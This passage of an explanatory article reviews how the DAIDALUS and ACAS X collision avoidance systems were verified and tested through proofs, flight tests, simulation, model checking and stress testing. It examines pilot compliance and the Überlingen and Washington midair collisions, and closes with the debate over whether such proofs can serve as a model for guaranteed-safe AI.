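| 40,000 ft | 1 | 5 ft/s | 4,343 ft |
| 20,000 ft | 1.5 | 7.5 ft/s | 4,449 ft |

With a constant factor of 2, DAIDALUS would predict a possible loss of well clear at 40,000 ft, because the miss distance could be under 4,000 ft. The prediction could disappear as the aircraft came closer. Narkawicz and colleagues therefore use a smaller factor at long range and increase it steadily as the distance shrinks, as in the last two rows. (Their printed formula reverses the conditions for the two ranges, but the accompanying text describes the rule this way.)

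The smaller factor reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves more errors outside the limit. If an aircraft's horizontal velocity error is normally distributed and equally likely in every direction, 86% of errors fall within two standard deviations, but only 39% fall within one.

### What the new theorems guarantee

For the error-limit method, Narkawicz and colleagues proved in PVS that

*if the true values are within the error limits, and the true aircraft states violate well clear, then the algorithm reports a violation.*

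The corresponding theorems for predictions assume that both aircraft fly straight.

Unlike the original detection theorem, this one allows the algorithm to report a violation that never happens. The proof doesn't establish how often the errors stay within those limits, which depends on the sensors and the chosen factors.

Version 2 also includes a second method, which predicts a violation only if its probability could exceed a chosen threshold. It uses a form of Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known mean and standard deviation. For a probability *p*, the chance of an error at least

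√(1/*p* − 1)

standard deviations from the mean, in either direction, is at most 2*p*. With *p* = 0.05, the formula gives 4.36 standard deviations for a chance of at most 10%. A normal distribution reaches 10% at only 1.64. The method is therefore very cautious when errors are close to normal, but it doesn't depend on their having that shape.

The probability theorem guarantees that the predicted interval contains every moment when the chance of a violation exceeds the threshold. It assumes straight flight and a fixed relationship between errors in horizontal position and errors in horizontal velocity. Narkawicz and colleagues call the second assumption a simplification.

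As of 2018, the team had translated both methods into code by hand but had not yet compared that code with the PVS model. They still had to choose the factors by running the software and checking whether alerts came early enough to meet DO-365. They expected to keep only one of the methods for operational use.

### Flight tests with DANTi

NASA also built DANTi (Detect and Avoid iN the cockpit), which shows DAIDALUS guidance on a tablet to pilots of small crewed aircraft. In 2017, NASA flew a Cirrus SR22 with DANTi against a Cessna 206 near a small airport in Virginia. *Evaluation, Analysis and Results of the DANTi Flight Test Data* (Carreño, 2020) analyzed 41 encounters from five of the flights. The aircraft met head-on or at right angles, in straight and level flight. For safety, they stayed 500 ft apart vertically, so the team raised the vertical threshold to 1,000 ft to make DAIDALUS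 respond.

The pilot followed the guidance in 35 encounters:

| Horizontal threshold | Encounters with a maneuver | Closer than the threshold | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 ft | 26 | 4 | 187 ft |
| 1,200 ft | 9 | 1 | 135 ft |

In four other encounters with the 4,000 ft threshold, the pilot deliberately ignored the guidance, and the aircraft passed 142 to 835 ft apart horizontally.

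The small shortfalls do not contradict the theorems, which assume exact inputs and a maneuver that starts immediately. Pilots in the tests often took 14 to 16 seconds to start maneuvering after the guidance appeared, and took as long as 22 seconds. The results show that the guidance can work in real aircraft with real delays, at least in simple encounters. They are not evidence about version 2, because a recorded data file shows that DANTi was running version 1.0.1.

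When the pilot ignored the guidance until the aircraft were close, the bands sometimes changed drastically from one second to the next. Carreño suggests that errors in the measured vertical speeds or the choice of settings may have caused this.

### Simulations of turning aircraft

Carreño then tested two releases of version 2 in simulation. A virtual pilot followed the guidance after a random delay, and each encounter varied slightly in its starting positions and speeds. The table below gives results for the newer release, 2.0.2e, with turns as the only maneuver, an average delay of five seconds and no wind. Severity combines horizontal and vertical closeness on a scale from 0%, for no loss of well clear, to 100%. "Severe" here means 47% or higher.

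| Encounter | Stayed well clear | Severe with guidance | Severe without a maneuver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, at right angles | 95.8% | 0% | 89.2% |
| Level, head-on | 95.9% | 0% | 96.8% |
| Intruder turns by 90° | 14.6% | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| Recreated collision, Cessna follows guidance | 0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Recreated collision, jet follows guidance | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The last two rows approximate a 2015 collision near San Diego between a Cessna 172 and a Sabreliner jet. The simulation starts about 30 seconds before impact, with the aircraft less than a nautical mile apart and the jet turning. If the jet follows the guidance, it can stop turning toward the Cessna. If only the Cessna follows it, the Cessna has to avoid a faster jet that keeps turning, while DAIDALUS projects a straight path for the jet.

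Climbing or descending helped the Cessna much more than turning. With the earlier release, 2.0.2b, 90.6% of the Cessna's encounters were severe when it turned, compared with 15.9% when it changed its vertical speed.

A 50-knot wind made little difference in the straight encounters, but it raised the severe share from 1.1% to 21.7% in encounters with a turning intruder. Carreño gives no figure for the same wind without a maneuver, so the increase may come from the changed flight paths rather than worse guidance.

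### Correct predictions, poor guidance

The simulations also revealed guidance that appeared and disappeared during a maneuver. In one encounter, release 2.0.2b showed a conflict and offered the pilot a right turn of 18° or a left turn of 12°. The smaller turn looked better but pointed the ownship into a strong wind, which slowed it over the ground.

At the lower speed, the predicted loss of well clear moved beyond the alerting time, so the band disappeared. A pilot could reasonably stop turning at that point. A few seconds later the conflict returned, and the pilot had to turn farther. After several repetitions, the left turn had grown to 67°:

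| Choice | Initial guidance | Turn finally needed | Distance off course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 18° | 18° | 1.16 nmi |
| Left | 12° | 67° | 7.88 nmi |

Carreño notes that the pilot would be right to take the missing band to mean that there was no conflict within the alerting time. The problem was how the guidance changed from one calculation to the next, which the theorems about individual predictions do not cover.

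The remedy was a "wrapper", a small program around DAIDALUS that adjusts the alerting time according to how soon the aircraft will be closest to each other. Carreño reports that it eliminated the intermittent guidance and the large detours. With 2.0.2b, it also raised the share of right-angle encounters that stayed well clear from 89.5% to 95.7%. With 2.0.2e, the wrapper had little effect on severity.

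### From guidance to automatic maneuvers

ICAROUS, NASA's software for small autonomous drones, uses DAIDALUS on flights where no remote pilot chooses the maneuver. A verified detector finds the conflict, and a verified resolver calculates the ranges of safe maneuvers. An optimizer then picks a maneuver from these ranges that suits the mission, such as inspecting a power line. The optimizer can be too complex to verify, so a verified check has to approve its choice. If the optimizer fails, the drone can use a simpler maneuver from the resolver.

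Consiglio and colleagues write that the resolver guarantees a correct maneuver always exists. That guarantee must depend on the situation, because DAIDALUS sometimes finds no recovery maneuver. Their paper describes the design and planned changes for small aircraft but gives no measured flight results.

### Evaluations from outside the DAIDALUS team

Carreño worked for a contractor, Compass Engineering, but NASA paid for the study, so the evaluation was separate but not fully independent.

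In their 2025 simulations, Stroeve and Kroon of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre compared their own system, which uses each aircraft's planned route, with ACAS Xu, which does not. In some encounters, aircraft with ACAS Xu kept turning away from each other and back toward their routes without ever reaching their destinations. They also often lost well clear, while aircraft with the other system did not. The simulations did not include DAIDALUS, but it doesn't use planned routes either, so it might have a similar problem.

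Serres (2022), at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, used simulation to analyze the safety of the second phase of the RTCA standard, in support of the FAA's order on DAA equipment. This phase of the standard applies whether or not a system uses DAIDALUS.

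## What the proofs leave to other evidence

The proofs about ACAS X show which advisories are safe in a model. Regulators also need to know how often the system will prevent a collision in real traffic and how often it will alert pilots unnecessarily. Both rates depend on how aircraft usually meet and what pilots usually do, so they have to come from data. The ACAS X developers relied mainly on simulation. Other researchers also used probabilistic model checking and adaptive stress testing to look for failures more systematically.

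### Random encounters and the risk ratio

Simulation starts with an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft approach each other. Researchers build such models largely from radar recordings. A computer then draws a large number of random encounters from the model and flies each one with the collision avoidance system, a procedure that the survey *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes as a common way to validate these systems. Flying the same encounters without the system gives a baseline, and the risk ratio compares the two:

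risk ratio = P(NMAC with the system) / P(NMAC without it).

As Bak and Tran pointed out, a good ratio can hide NMACs that the system itself causes. Suppose 1,000 simulated encounters end in an NMAC when neither aircraft has a collision avoidance system, and two invented systems produce these results:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| NMACs that the system fails to prevent | 100 | 60 |
| New NMACs that the system causes | 0 | 40 |
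| Risk ratio | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Analysts therefore need to count the two kinds of NMAC separately.

Simulations can include noisy sensors, slow pilots and turning intruders all at once, and can measure things that a safety proof leaves out, such as the alert rate. In FAA studies that used simulations based on real encounters, ACAS Xa improved safety by 20% over TCAS and issued 65% fewer alerts, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a collision in Washington. An early version of ACAS X reduced risk by more (47%) but alerts by less (40%). The optimization allows designers to give up some safety for fewer alerts, but these figures do not show that they did, because the two sets of encounters may differ.

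Estimating the probability of a rare failure by simulation requires a very large sample. In *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014) ran 38.8 million simulated encounters using an early ACAS X design and estimated the probability of an NMAC at between 2.48 and 2.58 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. All the encounters began on courses that made a collision likely. NMACs would be far rarer in ordinary traffic, so the sample would have to be much larger.

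### Calculating the probability from every state

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou used simulation mainly to check another method, probabilistic model checking, which examines every state of a finite model instead of a sample. It uses the probability of each next state to calculate the chance of a particular event from every starting point. The billions of run 13 counterexamples had no such probabilities, so nobody could tell from them which failures mattered most.

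The model covers the last 40 seconds before two aircraft meet horizontally. Its state consists of the aircraft's height difference, both vertical speeds, the previous advisory, and whether the pilot is following it. The intruder's vertical speed changes at random every second. The pilot has a one-in-six chance each second of starting to follow a new advisory, or one in five for a strengthened advisory. The original grid has 4.8 million states, and one of the finer grids has 536 million.

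From the worst starting state, the probability of an NMAC was 6.92 in 10,000. If the pilot always responded immediately, it fell to 2.3 in 100 million, about 30,000 times lower. Nearly all the risk in the model therefore comes from pilots who respond late or not at all.

The method also produces the sequence of events that leads to a failure. In this one, the pilot obeys every advisory at once:

| Time left | What happens | Ownship's height relative to the intruder |
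|---|---|---|
| 40 s | The ownship is climbing at 2,500 ft/min and the intruder is descending at 250 ft/min | 1,000 ft below |
| 22 s | The intruder starts to climb | About 150 ft below |
| 15 s | ACAS X orders a descent, just as the intruder's climb begins to slow | 50 ft above |
| 14 s | ACAS X strengthens the descent to 2,500 ft/min | |
| 0 s | The aircraft meet | 100 ft apart, an NMAC |

If both aircraft had kept their original vertical speeds, the ownship would have passed about 830 ft above the intruder, so ACAS X did not need to alert at the start. A proof that assumes the intruder flies straight does not cover this failure, because the intruder has to change its vertical speed twice. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou were encouraged that the most likely NMAC with an obedient pilot required such complicated behavior.

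Von Essen and Giannakopoulou also looked for advisories that switch off and on again. In one example, the ownship is descending toward a lower intruder. ACAS X issues a climb advisory, cancels it after two seconds, and issues a descend advisory one second later. The design penalized reversals, but only direct changes from climb to descend. They suggest that ACAS X may have switched to COC in between because this avoided the penalty and earned a small reward. A safe-region check would not reveal the problem because it evaluates each advisory separately.

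A third check looked for states where ACAS X gives no advisory despite a likely NMAC. It found them when two level aircraft are less than 100 ft apart vertically and about 12 seconds or less from meeting, where the chance of an NMAC exceeds 10%. The probability of reaching such a state from the starting states is at most 0.3%. The comparison with the safe regions could not show how likely such states are to occur.

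Von Essen and Giannakopoulou also calculated new tables on finer grids with the original penalties. They expected fewer NMACs, but the new tables issued fewer alerts and led to more NMACs. The extra precision had let the optimization reduce the total penalty by alerting less. When they instead searched for penalties that met a set of performance targets, a grid three times as fine in height reduced the simulated probability of an NMAC from about 2.6 to 2.1 in 10,000.

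The results are exact only for the finite model, which replaces continuous motion with jumps between grid points. For the original controller, the calculated probability of a near mid-air collision was 4.85 in 10,000 on a grid twice as fine as the original grid and 2.90 on the finest grid, compared with about 2.5 in the simulation. The coarser grids overstated the risk here, but nothing guarantees that they always will. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou did not have access to the current controller, so they analyzed an early version that Lincoln Laboratory had described publicly.

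In *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (2016), Genin, Schmidt and colleagues later applied the method to operational suitability as well as safety. Two of them, Schmidt and Gardner, also worked on the safe-region proofs, so the researchers treated the two methods as complementary.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Model checking needs a model small enough to enumerate. A realistic ACAS X simulator includes sensors, tracking software and pilots, and has far too many possible states. Adaptive stress testing treats the simulator as a black box and uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error optimization, to find the most likely way to reach a failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the setup for ACAS X, which works roughly as follows:

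1. At each step of an encounter, the search picks a seed for the simulator's random number generators. The seed determines the random events, such as sensor errors and the pilot's behavior.
2. The simulator advances one step and returns the probability of what happened.
3. If the encounter ends without an NMAC, the run gets the worst possible score. If it ends in an NMAC, its score is the sum of the logarithms of the step probabilities.
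4. The search repeats, concentrating on choices that led to better scores.

Adding log probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable failure gets the best score. Suppose one NMAC requires a single sensor error with a probability of 0.01, and another requires ten unusual intruder movements in a row, each with a probability of 0.2. The scores are ln 0.01 = −4.6 and 10 × ln 0.2 = −16.1. The search ranks the first failure higher because it is about 100,000 times more likely.

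Lee and colleagues belonged to the ACAS X validation team and tested several prototypes that the FAA supplied. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes their searches with two and three aircraft. The three-aircraft searches went beyond the safe-region proofs, which cover only one intruder. Separate proofs for each intruder would not be enough, because a climb that is safe with respect to one intruder could cause a collision with another. There might be no single advisory that is safe with respect to both, even if each intruder alone would be easy to avoid.

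Another version, differential stress testing, runs two systems through the same encounter and looks for cases where one fails and the other does not. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS. A new system can do better on average and still do worse than the old one in some encounters, and regulators would want to know about those before replacing equipment that has worked for decades. The team reported its results to the ACAS X developers, who could use them to improve the design and assess the remaining risk.

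The search cannot show that a system is safe, because even if it finds no NMAC, one may exist in a part of the simulation it never reached. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* says that neither the search nor random simulation necessarily covers every scenario, so neither provides a guarantee.

### How pilots really respond

All these results depend on an assumption about how the pilot responds. TCAS is designed for a pilot who responds within five seconds and reaches a climb rate of 1,500 ft/min. Kuchar and Drumm (2007) compared this assumption with radar recordings of climb advisories in the Boston area and found that only 13% of responses met it. In 63% of cases, the pilot maneuvered in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 24% the pilot maneuvered in the opposite direction. Some of the pilots in this last group had probably seen the other aircraft and decided they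 did not need to follow the advisory.

| Evidence | Pilot's response to an advisory |
|---|---|
| Safe-region proofs | Always complies, after at most 5 s for a first advisory |
| Probabilistic model checking | 60% start to comply within 5 s and 84% within 10 s |
| Probability limits for the VerticalCAS networks | Accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time |
| Radar recordings near Boston | 13% as assumed, 63% too slow or too gentle, 24% the wrong way |

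The model-checking percentages follow from the one-in-six chance each second. That model includes pilots who ignore an advisory for a long time, but not pilots who deliberately do the opposite. The safe-region proofs that include a delay allow the pilot to accelerate the wrong way, but only until the delay ends.

The recordings are about two decades old and involve TCAS. ACAS X issues fewer unnecessary alerts, so pilots may trust it more. The 24% also includes many encounters with no real danger, and a pilot facing an obvious threat may behave differently. Still, the figures make it hard to treat prompt compliance as a worst case. If most recorded responses violate a theorem's assumption, the theorem does not cover those encounters, even though most of them end safely.

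### Überlingen: two instructions that conflicted

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS issued an advisory for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed the TCAS advisory and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

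The two TCAS units had coordinated correctly. If both crews had followed their advisories at 1,500 ft/min, the vertical separation would have grown by 50 ft every second. Instead, both aircraft descended at similar rates, and the separation hardly grew.

The accident violated a different assumption for each aircraft. The Tupolev's crew did not comply, so a theorem about what happens when a pilot follows an advisory does not apply to their flight. The Boeing's crew did comply, but the first ACAS X proofs assume that the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed, and the Tupolev had just started to descend. Cleaveland and colleagues cite such "severe restrictions on the intruder's flight maneuvers" as a limit on earlier guarantees. Their game model allows an intruder to descend, but the Boeing's pilot would have needed to accelerate more than the Tupolev and know that this was necessary. Kouskoulas's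 group included coordinated advisories in its evaluation of run 15 but assumed that both pilots would follow them.

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou argue that the failure sequences model checking found represent the kind of unforeseen behavior that led to this accident. The comparison fits the Boeing's side well, because its pilots followed their advisory but the other aircraft changed its vertical speed at the wrong time.

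German investigators concluded in their 2004 final report that the Tupolev's crew kept descending after receiving a TCAS instruction to climb. They also found that the rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. No model of aircraft motion covers this cause, and the remedy was partly procedural. According to NTSB slides (2026), current FAA guidance is that pilots should follow a resolution advisory (an instruction to maneuver) immediately, even if it conflicts with air traffic control. This makes the assumption that pilots comply more reasonable, but only to the extent that they follow the guidance.

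### Washington: no advisory to follow

On 29 January 2025, a CRJ700 airliner and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The airliner was circling to land on runway 33. The helicopter was flying along the Potomac River and had no TCAS.

The airliner did have TCAS, which announced "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before the collision. This was only a traffic advisory, which warns the crew to look for another aircraft. Pilots must not maneuver on a traffic advisory alone. TCAS issued no resolution advisory because it blocks them below 900 ft when an aircraft is descending. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) states that TCAS worked as designed. The NTSB found that the airliner's crew saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

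Designers set the altitude limit because, in early versions of TCAS, aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger unnecessary advisories in arriving aircraft. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes this easier to avoid, but nobody lowered the limit. ACAS Xa has the same limit, so it would not have issued a resolution advisory either. According to Wagner, its traffic advisory came eight seconds earlier in a simulation of the accident.

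The safe-region proofs do not cover this situation. They permit COC only if some advisory would still be safe at the system's next decision, one second later. Below the altitude limit, the system cannot issue that advisory at any time before landing. The proofs also leave out the ground, so they allow an aircraft to follow a descend advisory forever. They assume that neither aircraft turns, but the airliner was turning. None of this makes the result wrong, and Jeannin and colleagues state that it holds under precise assumptions. But the comparison with the ACAS X score table could not have revealed the problem, because the block on low-altitude advisories is not part of that table.

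MIT Lincoln Laboratory investigated the gap with simulation. Its engineers used radar data or the NTSB's best estimates of the aircraft's positions, and ran each setup at least 100 times with different surveillance errors. They assumed that pilots would ignore traffic advisories and begin to follow a resolution advisory after five seconds, or after three if it was a later one. The NTSB report gives these results:

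| Change | Reduction in NMAC risk |
|---|---|
| TCAS can issue resolution advisories down to 300 ft | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa replaces TCAS and can issue them down to 300 ft | More than 90% |
| The helicopter carries ACAS Xr, with no change to the airliner's TCAS | More than 50% |

ACAS Xr is still in development, and the tested design stops issuing alerts below 200 ft. Lincoln Laboratory expected a much larger benefit if that limit were 100 ft. All three results assume perfect compliance, which seems optimistic given the Boston recordings. They also cover only one accident and do not count the unnecessary alerts that lower limits might cause on thousands of normal landings.

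In February 2026, the NTSB (2026) sent its recommendations to the FAA. Several concern ACAS X:

- Require the appropriate version of ACAS X on new aircraft that must carry TCAS, and retrofit existing ones.
- Study whether ACAS Xa could issue traffic and resolution advisories at lower altitudes, and require the change if it proves safe.
- Require ACAS Xr on all rotorcraft in Class B airspace, which surrounds the busiest US airports, once its standard is published.

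These would be large changes, because no aircraft was using ACAS Xa in operation when the NTSB completed its report in January 2026. The FAA had stopped certifying new TCAS designs in March 2022, but manufacturers could keep producing existing ones indefinitely.

After the accident, RTCA set up a team to examine changes to low-altitude alerts. *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop* describes a study in which NASA asked pilots for their views on lower limits. Pilots close to the ground are busy and have little room to descend, so an advisory that helps in one encounter could be a dangerous distraction in another.

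Better collision avoidance equipment would address only part of what went wrong. AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026) reports that the NTSB's probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach path. Controllers had also come to rely on helicopter pilots to see and avoid airliners. Both problems belong to the two layers of conflict management that come before collision avoidance, and the proofs take those layers as given.

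### Whether such proofs are a pattern for AI

Some AI safety researchers want AI systems to have guarantees with the same basic structure as the ACAS X theorems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the system affects its environment, a safety specification defines what is acceptable, and a verifier establishes that the system meets the specification in that model. In the first ACAS X proofs, the corresponding parts are the model of the two aircraft and the pilot, the requirement that no NMAC occurs, and KeYmaera.

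The main argument for this approach is that a proof covers every situation in the model, while testing can miss a critical one. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to include all future effects relevant to the specification, but not to describe the whole world. Where feasible, the model should be conservative, allowing more behavior than can really occur. The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of a violation rather than a claim that violations are impossible.

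Critics object that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for the physical world. They say that biology and chemistry are too complicated, and that even with perfect rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions. They add that engineers have known about these limits for decades. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a more moderate position. He favors using formal verification alongside other methods, but argues that many papers claim too much for it.

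Supporters accept that the limited use of formal methods so far may reflect serious difficulties. But they argue that the need for guarantees will grow as AI gives attackers more powerful tools, and that AI's improving mathematical ability will change what is possible. They also point to chip design, where engineers prove smaller components correct and test the whole with random inputs. Engineers can also make a design easier to verify. One team split up the problem of floating-point division so that a computer could prove a double-precision divider correct in 7.5 hours.

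Collision avoidance is an unusually favorable case for the supporters. The specification consists of two distances, the motion follows simple equations, and a few numbers describe an encounter. But the critics' objection still applies to the pilot. A cautious world model would have to allow for pilots who do the opposite of what TCAS advises, as some have done, but if the model lets the pilot do anything, the theorem is false in most encounters that need an advisory. AI that writes proofs faster would not change this, because the difficulty is in deciding what to assume about the pilot.

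A limit on probability only partly avoids the problem. Sydney Katz and colleagues calculated their limit rigorously, but it depends on the 20% chance that the pilot accelerates the wrong way, a figure that has to come from observation. The DAIDALUS theorems about sensor uncertainty likewise depend on measured errors.

Automation could remove the uncertainty about how a pilot responds to advisories. An uncrewed aircraft that executes its own advisories responds as designed, and engineers can test its delay and acceleration directly. The other aircraft may have a human pilot, so the model would still need assumptions about that aircraft.

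Adaptive stress testing has spread from collision avoidance to AI. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* lists autonomous driving and large language models among the method's later uses. The method requires a way to run the system and recognize a failure, but not a complete set of rules for how the world behaves, so it is easier to apply where critics doubt that a useful proof is possible.
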